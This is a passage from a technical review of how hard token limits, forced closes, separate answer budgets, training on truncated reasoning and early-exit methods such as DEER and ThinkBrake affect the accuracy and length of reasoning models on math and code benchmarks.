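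Both conditions had the same limit on total length, yet the interruption gave better results on both math tests and with every style of prompt, until the limit was loose enough for the results to converge. Twenty-five tokens are enough to state an answer but leave hardly any room for more reasoning, so most of the gain must have come from answers that would otherwise have been missing.

Nie and colleagues gave the answer a separate token budget, using a procedure that needs no training. The model first tries the problem in non-thinking mode, and the software accepts the answer if that attempt finishes. Otherwise, the model tries again with a thinking section, up to a limit. If the second attempt also fails to finish, the model continues from the unfinished text with thinking switched off and a fresh budget for the answer (128 tokens on GSM8K).

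They compared this with the same procedure minus the final step, so that an unfinished chain simply ended at the limit.

| Problems | Thinking limit | Accuracy with a shared budget | Accuracy with a separate answer budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 512 | 86.0% | 91.4% |
| MATH-500 | 2,048 | 55.0% | 67.2% |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | 71.8% | 74.0% |
| 106 hard problems from MATH-500 | 1,024 | 10.4% | 35.8% |

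On GSM8K, the extra step raised average output by less than one token per problem because few problems needed it. On the full MATH-500 set, average output was slightly lower with the separate budget. These output figures leave out the computation needed to process the unfinished chain again as input.

The benefit shrinks as the thinking limit rises, because fewer chains are left unfinished and there are fewer answers to recover. On MATH-500, about 91% of the problems that reached the thinking stage had unfinished chains at a limit of 2,048 tokens, compared with 55% at 4,096.

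An unfinished chain can contain most of a solution. At the 4,096-token limit, 157 problems still had unfinished chains, and the model answered 51.6% of them correctly from what it had. On the 106 hard problems, every chain hit the limit. A separate answer budget more than tripled the number of correct answers there, but about 64% of the answers were still wrong. Some of those problems may have been too hard for the model at any chain length. On others, the model had enough tokens to state an answer but hadn't finished the reasoning it needed.

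### Answers from an unfinished argument

Nie and colleagues ran another experiment on GSM8K that helps distinguish missing answers from unfinished reasoning. They gave Qwen3-8B up to 256 tokens for reasoning, then a separate budget of 256 tokens for its answer.

| Setup | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Thinking, with one 256-token cap for everything | 18.0% |
| 256 tokens of thinking, then a separate answer budget | 67.6% |
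| Non-thinking, with a 256-token cap | 87.0% |

The separate budget recovered 49.6 of the 69 points between the first and last rows, which is the source of the 70% figure above. Missing answers can hardly explain the other 19.4 points, because the model now had ample room to answer. It did worse when given unfinished reasoning than when given only the question.

The average lengths suggest a reason. The model used 255 tokens in the first setup and 263 in the second, so the separate answers seem to have averaged about 8 tokens. If so, the model usually stated a number at once instead of completing the calculation, the same mistake that gave $960 in the hall problem. In non-thinking mode, the same model wrote about 147 tokens and worked through the problem from the beginning.

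The harm from a cut also depends on the order in which the model presents its argument. Sun and colleagues limited Qwen-2.5-32B to 150 tokens on GSM8K, using the "Time's Up!" message in every case. The model scored 56.3% when prompted to reason step by step and 88.8% when prompted to give a quick answer and then verify it. With ample tokens, it scored 95.9%.

All these responses had 25 tokens reserved for an answer, so running out of space for it can't explain the difference. The limit mostly removes checking from answer-first responses, whereas in step-by-step responses it removes the steps that lead to the answer. The style made less difference to models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length, because they begin with a thinking section whatever the prompt requests. The 32-billion-parameter version went only from 72.3% to 76.7%.

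In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that incomplete reasoning misleads models. They tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 on problems from AIME, an American high-school math competition. Separate prompts told each model to reason freely, only in code, only in prose comments, or not at all. The researchers measured how many tokens each model used under each prompt without a limit, then repeated the test with caps at 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% of that length.

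| Model | Cap, as a share of usual length | No reasoning | Cut reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50% | 53% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30% | 47% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 67% | 17% |

Grok 4.1 was an exception. It still solved 83% of the problems with free reasoning at a tenth of its usual length.

Su and colleagues don't state how many problems they used, but their percentages are all consistent with 30 problems, the number in a full year of AIME. If they used 30, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 16 without reasoning and 5 with its reasoning cut at the 50% cap. A difference that large is unlikely to be luck, but the exact percentages could easily change with another set of problems.

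The difference is hard to interpret because Su and colleagues scored only whether the final answer was correct. They counted both wrong and missing answers as failures and don't report how many there were of each. A model that puts its answer last will often not reach it with half its usual tokens. Missing answers alone could therefore produce the 17%, even if the reasoning didn't mislead the model.

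The "no reasoning" condition is also hard to interpret. Its cap was a share of its own usual length, so those responses were cut short too, and the two conditions had different token budgets. A score of 53% is surprisingly high for competition problems answered without working. On another competition, with no token limit, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored no more than 10% in this condition. The model may have written some working despite the prompt, or seen the AIME problems in training. Nie and colleagues' 19.4-point gap is better evidence that an unfinished argument can do harm, because their model had a separate token budget for its answer.

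At caps of 30% and 50%, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0% when it reasoned in prose comments, but 43% and 47% when it reasoned in code. Su and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that a partial loop or condition still shows what the program is meant to do, whereas interrupted prose may lose its logical connectives.

Their scoring method suggests a simpler explanation. They ran the code to get its answers, and a program cut off halfway usually won't run. The successful responses may therefore have contained a complete program well before the cap, with only extra material after it. A program also doesn't have to spell out the arithmetic as prose does, because the computer does it. Code may then have survived truncation because its essential part came early, much as an answer-first prompt protected Qwen-2.5-32B.

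### Reasoning that continues after a forced close

A model may keep reasoning even after its thinking section is forced to end. NVIDIA (2025) checked for two signs of this in the Nemotron Nano 2 model.

Two signs showed that a model had not finished reasoning when the software inserted a closing tag. Its answer could be longer, making up for the reasoning it had lost. It could also write its own closing tag later, evidently because it had kept reasoning until then. NVIDIA called a response well formed if it contained exactly one closing tag.

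Before training on shortened reasoning, the model often gave compensating answers, and the share of well-formed responses dropped sharply at small budgets. NVIDIA then added training examples in which the reasoning broke off abruptly after 1,000 to 2,000 tokens but the final answer remained. About 5% of the training data contained deliberately shortened reasoning. After this training, the compensation disappeared and the model consistently produced well-formed responses.

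The most likely explanation is that the original model had seen closing tags only at the end of an argument, so a tag in the middle of a calculation was unfamiliar, and the unfinished calculation was a strong cue to continue. NVIDIA does not say how many correct answers were lost to either problem, so the comparison shows that the behavior exists and that training can remove it, but not how much it affects accuracy.

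In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested budget forcing on 500 competition math problems, using small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. With a thinking limit of 500 tokens, the whole response often ran to about 2,000 tokens or more. This was longer than with a limit of 1,000 tokens, because the shorter thinking section sometimes led to a much longer written solution.

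A developer who measured only the thinking section would have recorded perfect compliance with the token limit. Serving software may also fail to detect the problem, because reasoning that continues without a new opening tag looks like part of the answer.

A model that continues reasoning after the forced closing tag may still get the problem right, and might have got it wrong if it had answered immediately. In that case, forcing the tag saves no tokens but doesn't reduce accuracy. Adding a hard cap on total tokens, however, can lose the correct answer. If a developer allows 500 tokens for thinking and 1,000 in total, a response that needs 2,000 will end before its answer is complete, because the model spends the tokens reserved for the answer on further reasoning.

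### A 2,048-token cap on an ordinary reasoning model

Zeng and colleagues trained models to write shorter reasoning and used a hard token cap as a baseline. For the baseline, they ran an unmodified Qwen3-4B in thinking mode on four sets of math problems, with caps of 8,192 and 2,048 tokens.

| Problems | Accuracy at 8,192 tokens | Accuracy at 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.0% | 59.0% |
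| AMC | 72.3% | 32.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 55.4% | 26.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| Average | 62.4% | 31.9% |

At the lower cap, 93.3% of the responses ran out of tokens. Two versions of the model that Zeng and colleagues trained for brevity averaged 61.0% and 62.3% while using about 2,000 tokens per response. Reasoning of about that length can evidently be enough when the model has been trained to keep it short. However, the comparison slightly favors the trained versions, because they could use up to 8,192 tokens on a hard problem, and both averaged more than 2,048 on AIME.

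The baseline rules out one of the three causes, that the model ignored a forced close, because the software never inserted a closing tag. It cannot separate the other two. Responses that finished could account for at most 6.7 points of the 31.9% average, so at least a quarter of the cut responses must also have scored as correct, which means that many already contained an answer. In one example that Zeng and colleagues print in full, Qwen3-4B works out the answer 49, confirms it many times and marks it as final, all inside the thinking section.

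The cut responses scored as wrong may have contained no answer, or an intermediate result that the scoring program counted as the final answer. Zeng and colleagues don't report how many were of each kind. Finding out would require giving each of the same unfinished chains a separate token budget for its answer, as Nie and colleagues did. The number of correct answers would then show how much of the 30-point loss came only from running out of tokens before stating the answer.

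## When is a hard limit harmless, and can a model be trained to work within one?

A hard limit is harmless when the tokens it removes would have added nothing, as when a model is stuck in a loop. Training can make a model much more accurate within a limit, but the trained model is often less accurate on hard problems when it is later given more tokens.

A developer with a good content-based rule still has reason to keep a token limit. The limit fixes the maximum cost of a request in advance, and enforcing it takes only a counter. It also stops the reasoning when the answer never settles, a case in which a rule based on the answer settling would never trigger.

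### Loops

*Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* tested seven open models on six sets of programming tasks, with a hard cap of about 32,000 tokens. Some responses overflowed, meaning they used the whole cap on thinking and never reached an answer. For several combinations of model and task set, more than half of the responses overflowed.

A loop appeared in 94% of the overflowed responses. The detection program took the last 64 characters of the reasoning, found the nearest earlier copy and followed the repetition backward. It counted a loop only if the repeated stretch covered at least 2,000 characters and three full cycles. Because the program looked for copied text, it would miss a loop that changes its wording, but the models always chose the most probable next token, which may produce more loops than random sampling would.

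In the hall problem, suppose the model gets stuck repeating its check after step 5. It would have the same five steps at a limit of 1,000 tokens as at 30,000, so the earlier cut loses nothing. If it gets stuck repeating step 3 instead, a forced close leaves the argument unfinished, and the answer may well be wrong. But the model would never have reached step 4, and without the close it would give no answer. A cut does lose something when the argument is still progressing. At token 140, for example, the model was only 20 tokens from the result of step 4.

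A token counter can't distinguish these cases, and length is only a rough guide. Of the responses that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens and still produced an answer, 99% contained no detected loop. A 16,000-token limit would end many loops early, but would also interrupt long arguments that were going to finish. The study's loop test examines the text, but only after the response has ended. Running the same test during generation could catch a short loop long before any reasonable token limit, since 2,000 characters is roughly 500 tokens.

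### Limits that raised accuracy

The same study tried forced closes at every multiple of 4,000 tokens from 0 to 28,000, leaving the total cap unchanged. CodeReason-7B, an NVIDIA model specialized for code, gained almost 20 percentage points of accuracy at its best limit, averaged over the six sets of tasks. Three other models that often overflowed also improved. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, which overflowed less, roughly matched their usual accuracy.

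Prompts were less dependable. Under the best of four added instructions, CodeReason-7B still overflowed on more than 45% of tasks.

Closing the reasoning too early hurt performance on the harder programming tasks, where four of the seven models generally kept improving as the limit rose. OpenReason-7B had its best average with a limit of zero, which suggests that its reasoning did more harm than the forced close. Each model's best limit was chosen after the results were known, so a developer who has to choose in advance should expect smaller gains.

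Some models used far fewer tokens. The average output of Llama-R1-8B fell from about 15,000 tokens to 7,900, and its tokens per correct answer fell from about 300,000 to 61,000. The study calculated tokens per correct answer separately for each of six sets of tasks and then averaged the results, so a set on which the model solved almost nothing can dominate the average. Dividing the earlier average output of 15,000 tokens by the model's 29% accuracy gives about 52,000 tokens per correct answer, not 300,000.

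NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) reports a similar benefit for a model that handles images, audio and video as well as text. It compares two conditions, both with a maximum length of 16,384 tokens. One also had a thinking budget of 13,000 tokens and a grace period of 1,024, which left roughly 2,000 for the answer.

| Test | Maximum length only | With thinking budget |
|---|---|---|
| MathVista-Mini (math with images) | 80.3 | 82.8 |
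| MMLongBench-Doc (long documents) | 54.5 | 56.8 |
| CharXiv (scientific charts) | 61.8 | 64.0 |
| Video-MME (video questions) | 67.5 | 70.3 |
| RefCOCO (finding objects in images) | 90.4 | 90.6 |
| DocVQA (document questions) | 95.3 | 95.2 |

NVIDIA suggests that the budget may have ended loops on unfamiliar tasks and shortened wordy reasoning on simple ones, but does not report how often either happened.

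Both experiments compare a forced close with a hard cap. They show that answering from unfinished reasoning beats not answering, but not that cutting the reasoning short beats letting it finish.

### Training on reasoning that has been cut

The simplest way to prepare a model for a forced close is to train it on truncated reasoning followed by the original answer, as NVIDIA did with Nemotron Nano 2. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA did the same with 3% of the reasoning traces, cutting them at random to various budgets. It also removed highly repetitive reasoning from the training data, which should make loops rarer.

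The white paper on the Nemotron 3 family (NVIDIA, 2025) plots accuracy against the thinking budget for the finished model. The curves help users choose a budget, but measuring how much the 3% contributes would require a comparison with a version trained on uncut examples.

What a model learns from such an example depends on the answer. In the hall problem, the reasoning might be cut at token 140 and followed by the original answer of $2,040. If the answer repeats the calculation, the model can learn to finish its working in the answer, but if the answer is only a number, the model learns to state a result it hasn't derived.

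Silvestri and Cetin (2026), in *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation*, train directly on answers to cut reasoning. They start with two copies of a model and freeze one. The frozen copy reasons for up to 8,192 tokens and answers. The software then cuts that reasoning at a random point, anywhere from the beginning to the end, and gives the remaining part to the other copy, which learns to produce the same answer:

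loss = KL(frozen copy's answer probabilities, given all the reasoning ‖ trained copy's answer probabilities, given the cut reasoning).

KL divergence measures how far the trained copy's probabilities are from the frozen copy's. Suppose the frozen copy gives "2,040" a probability of 90% and "960" 10%. If the trained copy gives them 30% and 70%, the loss is 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.7), or about 0.79. If it gives them 80% and 20%, the loss falls to about 0.04. The loss covers only the answer tokens. The method needs no answer key, so the trained copy also learns the frozen copy's mistakes.

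Silvestri and Cetin tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on math and number puzzles. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B before and after training on problems like those in the test. Dolci is a set of harder math problems. After a forced close, the model had 200 tokens for its answer.

| Thinking limit | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Dolci |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 26.3% → 63.5% | 21.2% → 25.8% | 9.3% → 11.8% |
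| 512 | 83.2% → 92.1% | 45.4% → 58.0% | 11.5% → 15.5% |
| 2,048 | 93.6% → 93.8% | 80.8% → 85.6% | 17.2% → 19.9% |
| 8,192 | 94.5% → 93.6% | 91.4% → 91.2% | 34.2% → 24.2% |

The trained model also used fewer tokens when the limit allowed more. At the highest limit, its correct GSM8K responses averaged 247 reasoning tokens, down from 783, and its correct Dolci responses averaged 3,328, down from 6,915. The shorter reasoning barely lowered its score on GSM8K but lowered it by 10 points on Dolci.

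The choice of training problems also matters. A version trained on GSM8K gained 5 points on Dolci at the highest limit but lost 5 on MATH-500. Another model, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, rose from 56.2% to 87.8% on MATH-500 at the highest limit, 8,192 tokens, after training on number puzzles. Better handling of cut-off reasoning is unlikely to explain so large a gain at that limit. The original model may have failed to give its answers in the required format.

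### Separate budgets for thinking and answering

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Chain of Thoughts via Elastic Reasoning*, use reinforcement learning instead of examples. During training, the model gets up to 1,000 tokens for thinking and 1,000 for its answer. Thinking that reaches the limit is forcibly closed. The GRPO reward depends on the answer, so a response whose reasoning was cut off can still earn the full reward.

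Training a 1.5-billion-parameter math model this way took 200 steps, compared with 700 for L1-Exact and 820 for L1-Max. With a limit of 1,000 tokens for each part, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 4.8% to 17.5%. Without a limit, accuracy fell from 41.0% to 35.0%, and the model used 32.1% fewer tokens.

The results for code were better. The original 14-billion-parameter model solved less than 10% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest tasks, when its total budget was under 4,000 tokens, even with a separate answer budget. The trained version solved 37.3% with 1,000 tokens for thinking and 1,000 for the answer, and 47.0% when the thinking budget was raised to 4,000. With no limit, it solved 58.4%, compared with 58.1% before training, and its average output fell from 17,815 tokens to 11,145.

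Xu and colleagues then gave the math model a second round of training with a larger thinking limit of 3,000 tokens. Accuracy fell slightly at every limit they tested, including 3,000, where it went from 27.9% to 26.7%, so the larger training limit did not undo the effects of the smaller one.

### Several problems in one budget

*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) puts three math problems in one prompt and gives the model a single budget, such as 5,120 tokens, to solve them all. The reward depends on the share of correct answers and on the format. It includes no length penalty, but a model that uses 4,000 tokens on the first problem will probably not finish the third.

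They trained two models on 3,000 such groups, each mixing easy and hard problems. They then tested the models on single problems, with up to 32,768 tokens per problem.

| Test | 1.5B model: accuracy | 1.5B model: tokens | 4B model: accuracy | 4B model: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 40.0% → 33.3% | 8,482 → 3,173 | 70.0% → 83.3% | 20,773 → 17,498 |
| AMC 2023 | 85.0% → 87.5% | 5,713 → 2,637 | 97.5% → 100% | 10,457 → 7,128 |
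| Minerva Math | 43.4% → 48.5% | 5,413 → 2,494 | 66.2% → 68.4% | 4,576 → 3,338 |
| MATH-500 | 91.4% → 87.6% | 3,099 → 1,868 | 97.0% → 97.4% | 5,136 → 3,713 |
| OlympiadBench | 62.1% → 62.9% | 7,017 → 2,969 | 83.3% → 85.2% | 13,069 → 10,717 |

Yang and colleagues call this a "free lunch". The phrase fits the larger model, which improved on all five tests, better than the smaller one, which got worse on two. On AIME 2025, the larger model solved only four more problems and the smaller one solved two fewer. The smaller model's decline on MATH-500 is firmer evidence, since it solved 19 fewer of the 500 problems.

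They also tried a small penalty for every token, at two weightings, and both times the model collapsed into very short, wrong answers. They conclude that constraints are fundamentally better than penalties, but the experiment shows only that this penalty failed at those weightings. L1 was trained successfully with a length term in its reward.

### The cost of training at one limit

All of these methods are designed to change how a model handles length. Ordinary reinforcement learning can do so unintentionally, because developers usually cap responses during training to save money. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained three small models with GRPO under fixed caps, giving zero reward to any response that hit the cap without an answer.

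The table shows Qwen3.5-4B before and after training with a cap of about 8,000 tokens, tested on 60 AIME problems under various hard caps.

| Cap during the test | Original model | Trained at 8K |
|---|---|---|
| 4K | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8K | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16K | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32K | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64K | 78.8% | 56.5% |

A developer who tested only at 8K would see a 41-point gain and miss the 22-point loss at 64K. The same reversal appeared in all 18 main training runs (three models, two caps for each and three random seeds). With a 64K cap, the original Qwen model averaged about 27,000 tokens per AIME problem, and the version trained at 8K averaged about 6,000.

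GRPO's advantage formula suggests how this happens. Suppose two of eight responses finish with the right answer and six hit the cap. All six get a negative advantage, even if some were sound and needed another thousand tokens to finish. On the training problems, 79% of the original model's responses were longer than 8K tokens, so training constantly penalized long reasoning.

How much performance drops depends on the task. The 8K model scored only 2.2 points below the original at 64K on graduate-level science questions and 1.0 point below on LiveCodeBench, where its average length fell from about 38,000 tokens to 8,000. Training under a cap seems worthwhile on tasks where long reasoning adds little.

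Zavidnyi and colleagues then varied the training to see what would preserve accuracy at 64K.

| Training | AIME at 8K | AIME at 64K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 78.8% |
| Standard GRPO | 50.4% | 56.5% |
| GRPO that ignores responses cut at the cap | 38.3% | 59.7% |
| GRPO with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 32.4% | 70.1% |
| GRPO on easier problems (GSM8K) | 20.7% | 72.0% |
| GRPO with a forced answer after the cap | 7.0% | 77.2% |
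| Imitating correct responses that ended within 4K | 7.8% | 83.0% |
| Imitating correct responses cut at 4K | 18.5% | 40.4% |

None of these versions combines the full gain at 8K with the original accuracy at 64K. The forced-answer result seems to conflict with Xu and colleagues' success, but Zavidnyi and colleagues allowed 120 tokens for the forced answer, while Xu and colleagues allowed 1,000. Zavidnyi and colleagues also tested the model under an ordinary hard cap, which would not have detected any improvement in answering after a forced close.

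The models in the last two rows were trained by imitation, without reinforcement learning. Both sets of examples were correct and had about the same maximum length, but training on the cut ones nearly halved accuracy at 64K. Zavidnyi and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the reasoning ended naturally. The problems probably differed too, because the cut examples came from responses that originally ran past 4K, and harder problems tend to need longer responses. All the examples in the last run were cut, so the result doesn't predict the effect of NVIDIA's 3%, but it is a good reason to test the finished model with a generous budget.

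The tight budget seems not to have harmed Yang and colleagues' larger model. It trained with about 1,700 tokens per problem, yet used 17,498 on AIME 2025 and became more accurate. Perhaps it learned to associate the tight budget with prompts that contain three problems. The training objective also includes a penalty for drifting from the original model, and such a penalty helped in Zavidnyi and colleagues' tests.

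### Finishing sooner or guessing sooner

A model that does better under a tight token limit may have learned to finish its reasoning in fewer tokens, or to guess better from unfinished reasoning. Accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which, but some of the experiments provide partial evidence.

Xu and colleagues had one model write the thinking section and another write the answer. They used the original and trained math models in all four combinations on AIME 2024, always with 1,000 tokens for the answer.

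| Thinking by | Answer by | 500 thinking tokens | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 2.1% | 4.8% | 20.0% |
| Trained | Original | 3.5% | 7.9% | 24.0% |
| Original | Trained | 10.8% | 14.2% | 26.4% |
| Trained | Trained | 13.5% | 17.5% | 27.9% |

At 500 tokens, most of the gain comes from the answer. Blind guessing can't explain this gain, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. But the answer budget was twice the thinking budget, and the answers grew slightly longer as the thinking limit shrank, so the trained model was probably finishing its argument in the answer section. Repeating the test with only 25 tokens for the answer would show how much the model could do without space to reason there.

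Silvestri and Cetin's prompts ask for only the final answer after the thinking section, which leaves little room to continue reasoning in the answer. In Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, training raised Qwen3-4B's score from 11.7% to 27.2% with 32 thinking tokens. That is barely enough to try one or two combinations, so the model must have become better at finding a solution without writing out the search. On GSM8K, by contrast, the gain was under 4 points at 32 tokens but 37 points at 128, where some short arguments begin to fit. In one example, the trained model kept every step of a simple subtraction and division and dropped only the rechecking.

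Yang and colleagues say, based on a handful of examples, that their training removes wordy patterns but no mathematical steps. In one example, the original model degenerated into meaningless digits after more than 32,000 tokens, while the trained model solved the problem in 2,692. In another, the trained model supplied a factor that the original had left out, so the two solutions differed in more than wording. The examples can't rule out missing steps elsewhere, particularly in the smaller model, which lost accuracy on two tests.

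The clearest evidence that a trained model can finish its reasoning within a limit comes from Zavidnyi and colleagues, whose hard cap gave credit only to responses that ended on their own. The model trained at 8K scored 50.4% at that cap. When they forced the original model to stop reasoning and answer at about the same length, it scored only 21.7%, so the trained model was doing more than answering from the same unfinished reasoning.

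They also checked whether the model trained at 4K had merely learned to stop too soon, by extending its reasoning with "Wait" up to four times per response, as in budget forcing. Accuracy on AIME at 64K did not change, and they concluded that training had compressed the reasoning itself. But this added only about 2,600 tokens per problem, bringing the average to roughly 7,600, compared with 27,000 for the original model. The test shows that a little more reasoning doesn't restore the lost accuracy, but leaves open whether the model could still carry out a long argument if something other than "Wait" prompted it to.

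## Can a model be stopped when its reasoning is complete?

Early exit can often stop a model soon after it settles on an answer, but no signal tried so far reliably shows that the reasoning is complete and correct. On recent models, early exit often saves only a modest number of tokens, and a carefully chosen fixed budget sometimes saves more.

Early exit ends the thinking section when a signal appears, rather than at a set token count. It normally happens during generation, but the Step-GRPO method applies it during training instead.

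### Pausing for a trial answer

Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, introduced the best-known method, DEER. It works as follows:

1. The model reasons normally until it writes "Wait", which often marks a change of direction.
2. The software replaces that word with a prompt for the final answer, and the model writes a short trial answer.
3. The software calculates a confidence score from the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of the trial answer.
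4. If the score is above a threshold, the software inserts the closing tag and the model writes its real answer. Otherwise the software deletes the trial, and the model continues from where it paused.

The first version of DEER averaged the token probabilities. The later version uses their geometric mean:

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

One doubtful token lowers this more. The ordinary average of 0.99 and 0.20 is 0.60, but the geometric mean is 0.44.

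Suppose the model working on the hall problem writes "Wait" three times, each trial answer is two tokens long, and the threshold is 0.95. The probabilities here are invented.

| Pause | Trial answer | Token probabilities | Confidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After step 2 (80 tokens) | $3,660 | 0.70, 0.60 | 0.65 | Continue |
| After step 4 (160 tokens) | $2,040 | 0.96, 0.80 | 0.88 | Continue |
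| After step 5 (200 tokens) | $2,040 | 0.99, 0.98 | 0.98 | Stop |

The first trial is wrong because the model assumes that all 324 remaining seats sell. The second is right, but the model's confidence in it is too low, so the model writes another 40 tokens. After the third, the model stops reasoning and skips the 200-token check, which saves 200 tokens minus the few used for trials.

*DoubtLess* (Luo and Chen, 2026), which presents a competing method, explains that DEER's released code adds some rules. The code runs a trial only at the first ten "Wait"s. It also closes the thinking section at 80% of the token budget, whatever the confidence, so DEER in practice includes a fixed limit.

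### Confident wrong answers

DEER would probably miss the slip considered earlier, $3,420 instead of $3,240 in step 4. The third trial would return $2,220 with high confidence, because the reasoning would have just stated that number. The score measures how predictable an answer is given the reasoning so far, so a wrong answer can also score high if the reasoning clearly states it.

Yang, Si and colleagues found that Qwen3 models were overconfident in this way, and also required the model to write its own closing tag after the trial answer. *When Is Thinking Enough?* tested the confidence and closing-tag conditions separately on MATH-500. Confidence alone gave the lowest accuracy, and the closing tag alone did better. This may be because the model learned during training to write the tag when it had finished, but was not trained to keep an answer's probability low until it had checked the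 answer.

Another approach compares successive trial answers and stops when they agree. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) illustrate the difficulty with an example in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* They told Qwen3-32B that two people's ages were in the ratio 7:11 and added up to 162, and asked how old the older one would be in ten years. The correct answer is 109.

| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
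|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

A rule that requires two matching answers would stop the model at 128 tokens with the wrong answer, 99, which is the person's present age. A rule that requires three would avoid that error but would not stop the model until token 1,024, only 36 tokens before it finished on its own.

*When Is Thinking Enough?* proposes DTSR, a method in which the model judges its own reasoning. When the model writes "Wait", "Alternatively" or a similar phrase, and at least 64 tokens have passed since the last check, the software gives it the question and the reasoning so far in a separate prompt. The model rates how sufficient the reasoning is on a scale from 0 to 100, and the software stops the reasoning only if the score is 100. In one example, the first score was 75 and the fourth was 100.

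Asking for the score in a separate prompt seems to help. When the researchers asked for it in the middle of the reasoning instead, the average length on MATH-500 rose from 2,247 to 3,254 tokens and accuracy fell from 95.0% to 94.2%. They suggest that a model judges reasoning better when reading it as an outside observer. But a model that overlooked an error while reasoning may overlook it again while scoring.

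### Stopping without a trial answer

Song, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkBrake*, use a signal that the model already produces. At the end of each sentence, the software compares the probability of the closing tag with that of the likeliest other token, and stops the reasoning if

ln(probability of the likeliest other token ÷ probability of the closing tag) ≤ τ.

A threshold that suits one model can be useless for another. For Qwen3 models, τ is 0.1, so the reasoning ends only if the tag is at least about 90% as likely as its nearest rival. If "But" has a probability of 40% and the tag 37%, their log probabilities differ by 0.08 and the reasoning ends. If the tag has only 10%, the difference is 1.39 and the model continues. For Phi-4-Reasoning, τ is 2.5, which stops the model even when the tag is only about 8% as likely as its rival.

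Luo and Chen found that the rule never triggered on Qwen3-32B's text as written, because of how the model formats line breaks. It puts a single line break before its closing tags, but usually ends sentences inside the reasoning with a blank line, after which the closing tag is never likely. To make the rule work, they followed ThinkBrake's released code and replaced the blank line with a single line break before reading the probabilities.

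EntroCut, which dates from January 2026, is one of several methods that Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, group together because they rely on entropy. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible tokens:

entropy = −Σ p × ln(p).

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 97%, 2% and 1% give 0.15. Low entropy suggests that the model has settled on an answer, which again may be wrong.

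| Method | What the software reads | Content or uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| DEER | Probabilities of the trial answer's tokens, and whether a closing tag follows | Uncertainty |
| Answer agreement | Whether successive trial answers match | Content of the answers, but not of the reasoning |
| DTSR | The model's score for its own reasoning | Content, as the model judges it |
| EntroCut | Entropy of the token probabilities | Uncertainty |
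| ThinkBrake | How likely the closing tag is | Uncertainty |

The uncertainty signals do depend on content indirectly, since the model calculates its probabilities after processing the reasoning. But the software uses only the resulting numbers, so it can't distinguish between a high probability due to a sound argument and one due to a wrong figure in the last line. None of these methods checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones.

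### Original results and reruns

Yang, Si and colleagues first tested DEER on four models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. DEER shortened reasoning by 31–43% on average and raised accuracy by 1.7–5.7 percentage points. In the version published a year later (2026), they report that it shortened reasoning by 19.1–80.1% across 11 models and 10 sets of problems, and again raised accuracy slightly.

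The early accuracy gains call for some caution. Without DEER, the smallest model scored 5.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Guessing would give about 25%, so most of its responses can't have contained an answer that the scoring program could read. Tan, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Zero-Step Thinking*, ran the unmodified 7-billion-parameter model on the same questions. It scored 47.5% with an average of 8,447 tokens, whereas in the DEER experiments it scored 24.8% with an average of 3,453. A token limit was probably cutting off the DEER baselines. If so, some of the gain came from recovering missing answers, which any method that forces the model to stop reasoning and answer can do.

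Luo and Chen reran DEER and ThinkBrake on Qwen3-32B, with three attempts at each of 528 problems. The table shows changes from the model's normal behavior, with accuracy changes in percentage points.

| Test | DEER: thinking tokens | DEER: accuracy | ThinkBrake: thinking tokens | ThinkBrake: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | −8% | +1.1 | −4% | −1.1 |
| AIME 2025 | −10% | +2.2 | −3% | 0.0 |
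| HMMT 2025 (math) | −6% | 0.0 | −4% | −1.1 |
| AMC 2023 | −20% | +0.8 | −3% | +0.8 |
| OlympiadBench | −12% | +0.7 | −4% | −3.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | −2% | 0.0 | −37% | −2.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | −17% | −4.7 | −44% | −4.7 |
| All problems | −10% | −0.5 | −21% | −2.3 |

About 90% of the tokens that ThinkBrake saved came from GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, and accuracy fell on both. Song and colleagues had themselves reported mixed results. Qwen3-32B kept its accuracy with 8.2% fewer thinking tokens. Qwen3-4B-Thinking used 26.5% fewer, but its accuracy fell from 83.7% to 79.7%, with a drop of more than 13 points on AIME 2025.

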